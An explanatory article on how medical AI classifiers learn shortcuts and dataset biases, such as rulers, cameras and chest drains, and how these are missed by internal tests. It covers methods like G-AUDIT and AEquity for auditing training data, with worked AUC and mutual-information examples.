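# Testing medical AI and its training data for bias and shortcuts under real clinical conditions

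## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal it

Medical AI systems learn to recognise or predict disease from earlier patients' records, such as skin photographs, X-rays, laboratory results and doctors' notes. Developers usually test a system on records from the same collection that they held back from training. A system can do well on that test even if it has learned little about the disease, because medical records contain many things that correlate with illness but aren't part of it.

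ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes an example from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which a set of skin-cancer photographs comes from two clinics. One mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice that saw far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and staff at one of them regularly put a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* identifies this as the cancer clinic. A model could therefore score well by telling the cameras apart or detecting the ruler. Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher, asked people to imagine the same model on a smartphone: "There's no ruler. The camera quality is completely irrelevant." The example shows that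 the data make a shortcut possible, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a given model uses it. The group's method, G-AUDIT, searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of ordinary use. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) focuses on the cause, which is that the model exploits a correlation that predicts the answer in the training data but has no causal connection with the task. Combining these ideas gives a working definition for medicine, in which a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may fail elsewhere. A shortcut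 can be a problem even if it never fails elsewhere. If every skin clinic in the world laid rulers beside suspicious lesions and no others, a model that detected rulers would work equally well at every clinic, but it would still be close to useless because the ruler appears only after a clinician has become suspicious.

### Training, labels and scores

Each case in a training set has a label, which is the recorded answer, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" from a biopsy or a radiologist's report. A case also has attributes, which are its other recorded properties, such as the patient's age and sex, the hospital, the scanner and the year. During training, the model gives each case a score, and the training program compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual goal, called empirical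 risk minimisation, is the smallest average error on the training cases. This goal does not favour medical features over other features. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this kind of training picks up any feature that reliably separates the categories in the dataset used.

Before training, the developer sets some cases aside, normally at random, and later tests the model on them. This internal test guards against overfitting, in which a model has in effect memorised its training cases and does badly on new ones. External validation tests the model on patients from a hospital or other source that supplied no training data.

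Turning a model's scores into decisions requires a threshold, the score above which the model classifies a patient as sick. The false negative rate is the share of sick patients whom the model classifies as healthy. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as sick, and specificity is one minus that rate. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a disease is rare. If 1 patient in 100 has cancer, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but has a false negative rate of 100%.

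Researchers therefore tend to report the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC needs no threshold, and prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) does not affect it by itself. Adding a thousand healthy patients leaves the AUC unchanged if they are similar to the healthy patients already in the test, but can change it considerably if they are not. The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% actually have the disease.

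In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) argue that high accuracy on retrospective data does not establish a system's value for diagnosis. Its value also depends on who the patients are, how common the disease is among them, where the threshold is set and the consequences of each kind of error.

### How routine care puts cues into the data

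The ruler got into the photographs through routine care. Hospitals collect data to treat people, and treatment depends on how ill the staff think a patient is. A patient too weak to stand has an X-ray in bed, from a portable machine. A patient who is getting worse moves to another ward, has more frequent blood tests and perhaps goes on a ventilator. Each of these decisions leaves a mark in the record, such as a different image texture, a longer list of results or a tube across the chest. The mark correlates with the diagnosis because the same illness, or the clinician's suspicion of it, led to both.

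Chest drains are one of the clearest examples of a shortcut. A drain is a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest, a common treatment for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), which introduced G-AUDIT, mentions drains among the cues that earlier researchers found by inspecting images by hand. A model that has learned to equate drains with pneumothorax picks out patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and is most likely to miss untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would have mattered.

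Ink works similarly, since clinicians often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions an experiment in which markings next to harmless moles led a model to rate several of them as more dangerous and lowered its specificity.

A cue can also be a pattern in clinical records. Drenkow and colleagues point out that if two sites follow different rules about which tests to order, the orders and results can carry information about the site, and so about how likely the disease is there. Missing values can do the same. In the intensive-care records they analysed, a negative placeholder stood in for each missing temperature, so a model could detect that nobody had recorded one. The placeholder reflects what the staff did, and only indirectly the patient's condition.

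*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) separates the causes of such failures that an experimenter controls from those inherent in how clinical work generates data. A careful analyst can avoid mistakes in the first group, but site-specific clinical practices, which the paper puts in the second, have already shaped the records by the time the analyst receives them.

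Some cues have no explanation that a person would guess. Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New England, describes models that could "predict" from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or refried beans. Knees presumably show no trace of either, so something else in the images must have varied with diet. A radiologist would have had little hope of identifying it.

### Why an internal test misses a shortcut

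Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned the objects' positions, not their shapes. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which one the network was using. An internal test can expose rules that work only on the training cases, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

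The two skin clinics allow an exact calculation, with invented numbers. Clinic A has 1,000 patients, of whom 400 have cancer. Clinic B also has 1,000, of whom 100 have cancer. Take a model that recognises the camera and nothing else, and gives all of clinic A's patients one high score and all of clinic B's patients one low score. Clinic A supplies 400 of the 500 cancers, a share of 0.8, and 600 of the 1,500 patients without cancer, a share of 0.4. The AUC over all patients together, the pooled AUC, is

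0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70.

Within either clinic, every patient has the same score, so the model cannot rank one patient above another and the AUC is 0.50. Yet the AUC of 0.70 across both clinics would look promising in many papers.

A more realistic model learns something about both cancer and cameras. If its AUC is 0.75 within each clinic, and every score from clinic A is higher than every score from clinic B, its pooled AUC is 0.81. The table shows where both figures come from by grouping every pair of one patient with cancer and one without.

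| Patient with cancer from | Patient without cancer from | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly, camera-only model | Ranked correctly, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | Clinic B | 0.48 | 100% | 100% |
| Clinic A | Clinic A | 0.32 | 50% | 75% |
| Clinic B | Clinic B | 0.12 | 50% | 75% |
| Clinic B | Clinic A | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | | 1.00 | 70% | 81% |

In nearly half of the pairs, the patient with cancer is from clinic A and the healthy patient is from clinic B, so a model can tell which one has cancer from the camera alone. Only 8% of pairs have a patient with cancer from clinic B and a healthy patient from clinic A.

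Testing the model on a random fifth of the patients, held back from training, does not reveal the shortcut. The held-back group will contain about 80 patients with cancer and 120 without from clinic A, and about 20 with cancer and 180 without from clinic B. These are the same proportions as before, so the camera-only model again gets an AUC of about 0.70. Ten times as many patients would give the same AUC with a smaller margin of error. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that enlarging a dataset does not remove its systematic biases.

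The overall false negative rate has the same weakness. With the threshold set between the camera-only model's two scores, the model misses 100 of 500 cancers, or 20%, but the rate is 0% at clinic A and 100% at clinic B. A difference in error rates between groups of patients is called a fairness gap, and here it is the largest possible.

If the same mixed model is tested on different patients, with cancer in 250 of the 1,000 at each clinic, its pooled AUC drops to 0.625, well below the 0.75 it achieves within either clinic. Relying on the camera now lowers the AUC, because the model ranks clinic A's healthy patients above clinic B's sick ones as often as it ranks clinic A's sick patients above clinic B's healthy ones. So whether a shortcut raises or lowers the pooled AUC depends on the mix of patients in the test. An internal test has the mix that raises it, because its patients come from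 the same data as the training set.

### The same effect in mammography

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) found this in real data. They used the term "AUC paradox" for a pooled AUC that is higher than the AUC of any of its parts. They trained models to detect breast cancer on 120,112 exams from Washington University in St. Louis and 16,693 from a British collection. In their test set, cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams and 31.4% of the British ones. The British figure is high because the collection was assembled with extra cancer cases, so it does not reflect the cancer rate among British women.

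The American data had a related difference, between two kinds of exam. Screening exams are for women without symptoms, while diagnostic exams usually follow up a symptom or a suspicious finding. Of the diagnostic exams, 10.2% showed cancer. One of the models had an AUC of 0.903 on both kinds of exam together, but 0.862 on diagnostic exams alone and 0.861 on screening exams alone.

The researchers first tried balancing the training data by country, drawing cancers and non-cancers equally from both sources. The paradox between exam types still appeared in this model. The researchers then also dropped all diagnostic exams from training.

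| Exams in the test | Original model | Balanced by country | Balanced, and trained on screening exams only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK screening, pooled | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| US screening | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| UK screening | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| US screening and diagnostic, pooled | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.862 |
| US diagnostic | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.809 |

In the top three rows, the pooled AUC falls from left to right while the figure for each country rises. A developer who chose a model by its pooled AUC would have picked the one that screened worst in both countries.

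In the last column, the AUC on American screening exams went up even though dropping the diagnostic exams removed 2,617 of the 3,467 American cancers from training. The system did worse on diagnostic exams, which is acceptable only because it was meant for screening.

Tsue and colleagues also tested for the bias directly. They built one test group in which relying on country would help the model (British cancers, American non-cancers) and one in which it would hurt (American cancers, British non-cancers). The original model's AUCs on the two groups differed by 0.367. After balancing by country, the difference was 0.092.

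The American screening test set held only 102 cancers, so the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that allow for chance in the choice of test cases, are wide. The comparison of exam types is less certain because the interval for the pooled figure (0.886 to 0.919) overlaps with the interval for screening (0.818 to 0.898). The comparison between countries is more certain because the pooled interval (0.936 to 0.954) lies above those of both sources (0.792 to 0.878 and 0.875 to 0.906). A simulation also supports the mechanism. The researchers generated two artificial datasets, each with an AUC of 0.7, and gave one of them far more positive cases and higher scores throughout. The pooled AUC was 0.85.

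The paradox is a warning sign, but its absence does not rule out a shortcut. The last of the three models generally gave higher scores to exams from the newer of two scanner types, where cancers were more common, yet its pooled AUC did not exceed both of the separate ones. Tsue and colleagues recommend reporting each subgroup separately or equalising prevalence across the sources in the test. Separate reporting is safer, because equal prevalence can make a pooled figure too low, as it does for the two skin clinics. Both methods require someone to have thought of the attribute and recorded it.

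### Three ways in which groups can differ

Balancing the data helped in mammography because the problem was how many cancers each source contributed, but it does not fix every bias. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024) argues that biases that look alike in a dataset can have different causes and need different treatment.

They start from an ideal. Split what an image contains into two parts: the features that the disease causes, *X_Z*, and the features that give away which group the patient belongs to, *X_A*. The group may be a sex or an age band, but it may equally be a hospital with its own scanner. Write *Y* for the label and *S* for the way in which patients came to be in the dataset. The dataset is free of bias if

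P(*Y* | *X_Z*, *X_A*, *S*) = P(*Y* | *X_Z*, *S*).

The condition means that once you know what the disease looks like in an image, the group gives you no further information about the label. It fails for the skin clinics because, of two equally ambiguous lesions, the one photographed with clinic A's camera is more likely to be labelled "cancer". Even a model with no training error would reproduce this bias, so Jones and colleagues distinguish bias in the dataset from the errors that an imperfect model adds.

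The condition can fail in three ways, and each has harmless and harmful versions.

Disease rates in a dataset can differ between groups because the disease is more common in some groups or because of how patients came to be included. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and a dataset of brain scans ought to reflect that. But if some racial groups have poorer access to dermatologists, the patients who reach a clinic will misrepresent how common skin cancer is in each group. A model trained on their data will be miscalibrated wherever that distortion is absent. Jones and colleagues consider several remedies for this distortion sound in theory: collecting more data, resampling so that each group has a similar mix of sick and healthy people, or training the model so that it cannot use group membership.

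Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density, and a model should learn this biological difference. But if hospitals in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than hospitals elsewhere, the same disease will look more advanced in that region's images, and the link between image and diagnosis will vary by region. Equalising the numbers from each region does not change that link. Jones and colleagues doubt that there is any general remedy other than collecting better data.

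**How people label it.** Doctors may consider a patient's age when deciding whether a scan shows osteoporosis or a similar condition. If the hospitals that will use the model do the same, it is acceptable for the model to do so too. Suppose instead that software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports and is less accurate in Spanish than in English. Patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals then get worse labels, and an image model can learn to associate those hospitals' scanners with the errors. Fixing this requires relabeling the cases by one consistent standard, because resampling the data doesn't correct the labels. The test labels contain the same kind of errors, so the test results are unreliable too.

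Often no statistical test can show which of these is present. Suppose the only evidence is that 40% of clinic A's patients and 10% of clinic B's are labelled "cancer". General practitioners may be sending their worrying cases to clinic A. Or the patients may be much alike, but clinic A's pathologists call borderline lesions malignant and clinic B's do not. Either explanation would produce the same figures, so someone has to find out how referrals work or have one pathologist read slides from both clinics. Jones and colleagues state the general result that, for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the data equally well, and the same remedy can be right under one and wrong under another. They stress that even in the paired examples above, observational data alone cannot distinguish the harmless version from the harmful one.

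Later experiments support part of this. Müller and Berens compared remedies on data that included chest X-rays, where they treated the patient's sex as a misleading cue for fluid around the lungs. How much models relied on a cue depended on how closely it was associated with the disease in the training data. Rebalancing, which here meant repeating under-represented combinations of cue and disease, worked best together with methods that push the model to store information about each separately. Müller and Berens assume that the researcher already knows which attribute is misleading, but the dataset may not reveal this.

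### Shortcuts and legitimate risk factors

A list of suspect attributes can't settle what counts as a shortcut, as the example of age shows. A model can often read a patient's age from a scan, and age predicts many diseases, so statistically it resembles the ruler. Yet a neurologist who ignored a patient's age when considering Alzheimer's disease would diagnose it less well. Jones and colleagues warn that forcing a model to ignore age discards clinically meaningful information. Where age is hard to read from the image, it may even be right to give it to the model.

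As a rough test, they suggest imagining the model in use somewhere without the dataset's distortions and asking whether the attribute would still be linked to the disease. Age would still be linked to Alzheimer's disease, but rulers would not be linked to melanoma in a clinic that left them out of its photographs. Drenkow and colleagues make the same distinction in their own audit. They treat a feature with a causal role in the disease as useful, however strongly it predicts the label, and they need someone who knows the field to identify those features.

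The test is less clear-cut when a dataset exaggerates a real risk factor. Suppose researchers recruit patients with dementia from a memory clinic and healthy volunteers from among their students. Age is a real risk factor for dementia, but in this dataset it separates the groups almost perfectly, so a model could reach a high AUC from age alone, without using any information about the brain. The model would have learned a real link between age and dementia, but one that recruitment made look stronger than it is.

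Even when age is a legitimate predictor of disease, it can make a model look more useful than it is. If old patients are much more likely to be ill than young ones, a model that uses only age will have a good AUC across all ages, but it cannot tell which of two 75-year-old patients is more likely to be ill. The AUC among patients of similar age shows whether the model adds anything to age, which the doctor already knows.

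## Statistical audits of a dataset before a model is trained

In the two-clinic example, a model can exploit the camera because the camera is related to the diagnosis and can be identified from the photograph. A developer can check for both conditions before training a diagnostic model. Drenkow and colleagues built these checks into G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). For each recorded attribute, the method calculates utility, which is how much knowing the attribute helps predict the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can identify the attribute from the image or record. Attributes that score high on both are the most likely shortcuts, because an attribute must be both detectable and related to the label for a model to exploit it.

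The group posted a preprint in 2025, and ICT&Health reported in July 2026 that *npj Digital Medicine* had published the study. Much of the experimental support is older. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version that handled only images.

### Calculating utility

Utility requires only a table of labels and attributes, without any images. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a label *Y* with two possible values, one of which has probability *p*,

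H(*Y*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label, which is the average drop in uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*).

At the two skin clinics, 500 of the 2,000 patients have cancer, so *p* is 0.25 and H(*Y*) is 0.811 bits. For clinic A's patients, *p* is 0.4, which gives 0.971 bits, and for clinic B's, it is 0.1, which gives 0.469 bits. Each clinic has half of the patients, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.720 bits. The utility of "clinic" is therefore 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits.

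That is only about 11% of the original uncertainty, but it was enough to give the camera-only model an AUC of 0.70, so a utility that looks small can still matter.

G-AUDIT then subtracts the agreement expected by chance, because an attribute with many categories, such as age in five-year bands, will match the labels slightly by accident. It also rescales the result using the entropies of the attribute and the label, so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. With two clinics and 2,000 patients, chance agreement is negligible, and the usual ways of rescaling would give a utility between 0.09 and 0.11.

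### Measuring detectability

To measure detectability, the researchers train a model to predict the attribute from the image or record. They split the dataset into several parts, train on all but one, predict the attribute in the part left out, and repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and the predicted one.

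This procedure can go wrong when the attribute and the disease are related. A network might recognise skin cancer perfectly but be unable to tell the two cameras apart. If it guesses "clinic A" for every cancer and "clinic B" for every other lesion, it will be right for the 400 patients with cancer at clinic A and the 900 without it at clinic B, or 65% of the 2,000 patients. The cameras would then seem detectable even if they left no trace in the photographs.

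Pavlak and colleagues used an "invisible artifact" to show that networks can appear to detect an attribute that isn't in the images. They left a set of skin photographs unchanged but assigned each one a made-up attribute correlated with malignancy. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the attribute well above chance. Once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the networks' apparent ability to detect it was indistinguishable from zero.

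G-AUDIT controls for the diagnosis by training a separate model for each label to predict the clinic. One model is trained only on malignant lesions and another only on benign ones, so recognising cancer no longer helps predict the clinic. This controls only for differences that the label records. If clinic A's cancers are more advanced than clinic B's, a model trained only on cancers could still use how advanced the disease is to identify the clinic.

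Training a separate model for each outcome is appropriate when the disease affects the data, as a tumour affects how a photograph looks, but wrong when the data come before the outcome, as when a hospital uses the first day's measurements to predict death. Suppose that half of a ward's patients have wounds and half have a severe infection, independently of each other, and that patients die if they have either. Among the patients who died, everyone without wounds had an infection, compared with half of those with wounds. Splitting the data by outcome therefore creates a link between wounds and infection that does not exist across the whole ward. Statisticians call an outcome with two such causes a collider. For data of this kind, Drenkow and colleagues train one model on all the patients.

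Controlling for the label could hide detectable cues. To check, Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to images at decreasing strengths, down to levels people can't see. The controlled test still detected noise so faint that a network's AUC for finding it was only 0.71. At a tenth of that strength, neither the network nor the test could detect the noise.

### Audits of photographs, notes and intensive-care records

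The largest image audit covered ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs with 25,331 training images. Drenkow and colleagues grouped its diagnoses into malignant and benign and left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
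| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe how the photographs were made. Height and width are odd cues because the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit. The networks must have been using something else that varied with the original dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that the original dimensions are a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

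This agrees with Pavlak and colleagues' audit of HAM10000, an older dataset with images from two sites. They set aside age, sex and location on the body as clinically relevant and ranked the remaining attributes. The source of the image ranked first, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings. They believed they were the first to document image source as a potential shortcut in HAM10000.

The second G-AUDIT study concerned stigmatising language in medical notes at Johns Hopkins. A model receives a keyword with ten words on either side and classifies what the wording implies about the patient. "Claims", for example, may cast doubt on a patient's account of brushing their teeth, or it may refer to insurance. The 5,201 annotated passages cover three tasks: doubts about a patient's credibility, remarks about compliance with medical advice, and descriptions of appearance or demeanour. A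 model that relied on a patient's race or sex would distort estimates of how often doctors use such language about each group.

For compliance and appearance, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the strongest candidate for a shortcut. A model that relies on specialty can still treat groups differently, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these data were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Since it was unclear whether the wording or the label came first in the causal order, the researchers calculated detectability both ways, and the results differed little.

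The third study used 34,386 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, to predict death using data from the first 24 hours. Many of the most detectable attributes were markers of missing values, like the placeholder for an unrecorded temperature. Ventilator use and several drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure were also highly detectable. The six kinds of model that predicted the attributes gave somewhat different results, and the stronger ones did not always find more. Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several models of varying complexity.

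The choice of model matters for images too. A probe of a trained cancer classifier recovered each of the seven skin-lesion attributes better than the audit's own predictor did. For location on the body, the probe scored 0.624 and the predictor 0.288 on F1, a measure of classification performance where 1 is perfect. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the classifier was a larger network and the probe did not control for the diagnosis. Still, an attribute that has low detectability with a small network may be more detectable with a larger one.

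### From utility to a possible loss of AUC

A developer can't judge how serious a utility of 0.05 is from the number alone, because the values aren't comparable between datasets and there is no accepted threshold. Drenkow and colleagues therefore offer an optional calibration with an artificial cue that a model can't miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table.

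They begin with a cue that matches the label in every case, then flip it in randomly selected cases to reduce its utility. They train a diagnostic model at each level of utility and test it twice. In one test, the cue has the same relation to the label as in training. In the other, it is always wrong, so every benign lesion has the watermark and no malignant one does. The difference between the two AUCs is the worst-case loss for a cue of that utility. For cues with the same utility as the leading skin-lesion attributes, the loss was about 0.2. Some attributes in the intensive-care data had high enough utility for a similar loss.

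If the cue and the disease are each present in half of the cases, a utility of 0.05 means that the cue agrees with the label about 63% of the time. In the second test it never agrees, which is why such a weak cue can do so much damage. Few hospitals would produce such a complete reversal, and a real attribute may be harder to detect than a watermark, so 0.2 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

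Pavlak and colleagues have better evidence that the two measures predict damage to models. They inserted various artificial cues into skin images, trained models on the altered images and measured how far the AUC fell in the worst case. The AUC fell further for cues with higher utility. Among cues of equal utility, the more detectable ones generally did more harm (rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80). The test classified 32 of the 36 combinations of cue and bias as visible. The four it missed all involved mild image compression, which had almost no effect on the models. But the cues were inserted one at a time, so the results are weaker evidence about hospital data, which contain many correlated cues at once.

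### What a high or low rank can mean

A model could use a highly ranked attribute to improve its predictions, but a particular model may not do so if the data contain a better signal. The audit is useful because developers can run it while they can still collect different data.

Someone with clinical expertise also has to judge whether the attribute is legitimate. A doctor would expect drugs that raise blood pressure, for example, to predict death, because patients who need them are very ill. But their use also depends on when staff decide to start treatment, and a hospital that starts earlier will have healthier patients on the same drugs. The figures for utility and detectability are the same whichever of these explains the association.

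Age raises the same difficulty, but a trained model can provide evidence that the dataset lacks. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of eye-image models, proposes checking whether a model's scores rise with age among patients who don't have the disease. According to the study, a real link between age and the disease can't explain such a correlation. Because the check needs the model's scores, it can't be part of an audit done before training.

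Low ranks need as much care as high ones, because G-AUDIT considers one attribute at a time and assumes that any attribute related to the label will have some utility by itself. Suppose one hospital photographs cancers with camera 1 and harmless lesions with camera 2, while another hospital of the same size does the reverse. If half the lesions at each hospital are cancers, neither hospital nor camera has any utility alone, but together they determine the label. To detect this, an auditor would have to think of testing the combination.

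The zero utility for skin colour means only that skin colour did not help to predict malignancy in that dataset. A model trained on the data could still work less well on some skin colours. For example, if 1% of patients have dark skin, and cancer is as common among them as among everyone else, the utility is exactly zero, but the model has very few examples of cancer on dark skin to learn from. Utility measures association, so it can't show that a group is scarce or that its disease is harder to recognise.

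So far, the published tests of G-AUDIT appear to come from its developers. The nearest outside evidence is from *ShortKit-ML*, an April 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in models' internal representations. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 detectors on artificial data. Three of them reported a shortcut when there was none, but requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. The comparison did not test G-AUDIT, but it is a reason to be cautious about any single detector.

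### Learning curves for groups of patients

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a method for addressing groups that are scarce or hard to learn. It estimates how difficult it is to learn from each group's data and uses the estimate to guide what data to collect.

The method starts with a small sample that has equal numbers from each group. The chest X-ray study used 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, which was 3% of the available data. An existing image model converts each X-ray into a list of numbers. The researchers then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on increasing numbers of cases from one group with one label. They plot the reconstruction error against the number of cases, and the curvature of a curve fitted to these points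 gives a value called AEq.

AEq is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size, so an increase of 1 means that the estimated sample size doubles. A higher value suggests that the model will need more or better examples from that group. Values can be compared only between groups with the same label and the same underlying model.

AEquity uses the values in two decisions, starting with the choice of label to predict. If the values differ markedly between groups for one candidate label, that label may mean different things for each group, and the method selects the label with the smallest difference. In insurance data, it selected a count of chronic conditions over cost as a proxy for medical need.

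The researchers also use AEq to decide which patients to add. They combine the groups and recalculate it. If the combined value is no higher than the groups' own values, they infer that the problem is sampling and that a balanced dataset is enough. If combining the groups raises the value, they infer that one group's data are more complex and collect more cases from that group. For sex, the method recommended balanced sampling for all nine findings in the X-ray data. For race, with the larger of two models, it recommended prioritizing one group for five findings and keeping the natural mix for the other four.

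Gulamali and colleagues report that this reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding, in the smaller model, a ResNet-50. For the larger model, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, the table gives the AUCs for the five findings on which the method changed the mix. Each cell lists the AUC for White patients, then Black patients.

| Finding | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | Transformer, before | Transformer, after |
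|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.818 / 0.744 | 0.808 / 0.737 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.851 / 0.846 | 0.843 / 0.840 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.790 / 0.737 | 0.795 / 0.744 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.778 / 0.771 | 0.778 / 0.784 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.861 / 0.861 | 0.863 / 0.863 |

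A percentage reduction in the AUC gap between Black and White patients does not show how large the gap was or whether the model improved for either group. The 96.5% reduction is for cardiomegaly, where the gap was only about 0.01 before the change. The smaller model's result for atelectasis is the kind one would hope for, since the AUC rose by 0.05 for Black patients and did not fall for White patients. For consolidation, the gap narrowed while the model became worse for both groups, and for pneumonia it narrowed because the AUC for White patients fell.

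The transformer performed better overall, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.74, but the method achieved less on it. Pneumonia detection improved for Black patients without getting worse for White patients. But the two widest gaps among these findings, for pneumothorax and consolidation, barely changed. The intervals for Black patients were also wide, from 0.71 to 0.78 for pneumothorax before the change.

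Gulamali and colleagues also compared White patients with Black patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The method reduced the gap in false negative rates between these two groups by a third.

Another study used data from 47,261 participants in a US national health survey to predict death. AEquity selected death within five years as a less biased label than death within one year, and the researchers then prioritized data from Black participants. They report reducing bias by up to 80%. The published AEq values are 7.00 for White participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.00 for both groups combined. The paper describes the combined value as higher than the other two, but it equals the value for White participants. The stated procedure also prioritizes the group with the higher value, which here is White participants. There may be a misprint, but the example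 as published doesn't follow the method.

A more basic problem with choosing the label on which groups look most alike is that a disease may really take different forms in two groups, in which case the most accurate label may be one on which they differ. Jones and colleagues argued that data alone often can't show whether a difference between groups comes from biology, recruitment or labelling. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They write that AEquity may show that one group's data are more complex, but can't confirm that late treatment is the reason without information on access to care. They also note that replacing a distorted label requires a trustworthy new one, which takes experts' time and money.

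### Cues that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can test only attributes recorded in the dataset. The 2025 study *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes ISIC 2019 as known for colourful plasters near benign lesions and for rulers and skin markings beside malignant ones. None of these is among the seven attributes in the ISIC 2019 audit, so it could not have found the ruler cue, which is the standard example in news coverage of G-AUDIT. Pavlak and colleagues could rank rulers in HAM10000 because they had additional public metadata on which images contained one.

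Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have detected chest drains automatically. That is true only if the dataset records which patients had a drain, and someone may have to inspect the images by hand to create that record.

Some newer methods avoid the need for such records by analysing a trained model, so they cannot find shortcuts before training. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) makes working without annotated shortcuts a design requirement for an audit. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for recurring image regions that contribute to shortcuts in public collections of skin lesions, chest X-rays and tissue slides.

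Privacy is one reason why datasets contain little information about patients. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) points out that the details needed to check a dataset for bias can also help someone re-identify patients. Of US brain-MRI studies from 2010 to 2020, 77% reported the participants' sex, but only 10% reported race and 4% ethnicity. None of the four public fetal-ultrasound datasets it lists includes demographic information, so an audit could not check them for bias by age or ethnicity.

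When a dataset has no attributes to analyse, reviewers can still read its documentation. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review from August 2026, manually rates public collections as low, moderate or high risk in each of seven categories of bias. The reviewers found no established checklist for public imaging datasets used in training, so they adapted criteria from tools made for other purposes. They enter "not available" when the documentation is insufficient. Such a review can identify a poorly described dataset, but it can't measure how strongly a cue is related to the label.

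Researchers often discover flaws in a public dataset years after its release, and later users may never hear of them. CheXpert, a widely used collection of chest X-rays, was released without a datasheet, the recommended description of a dataset's origin and contents. Some of its creators later helped write one, but the original dataset does not link to it.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a living review to keep such findings together. A central paper, updated periodically, would link to documents on individual datasets, each with a permanent identifier. A searchable database would link each dataset to later reports of shortcuts, additional annotations and new datasets derived from it. The 2025 demonstration linked 16 datasets to 24 of these later findings, all concerning skin lesions or chest X-rays.

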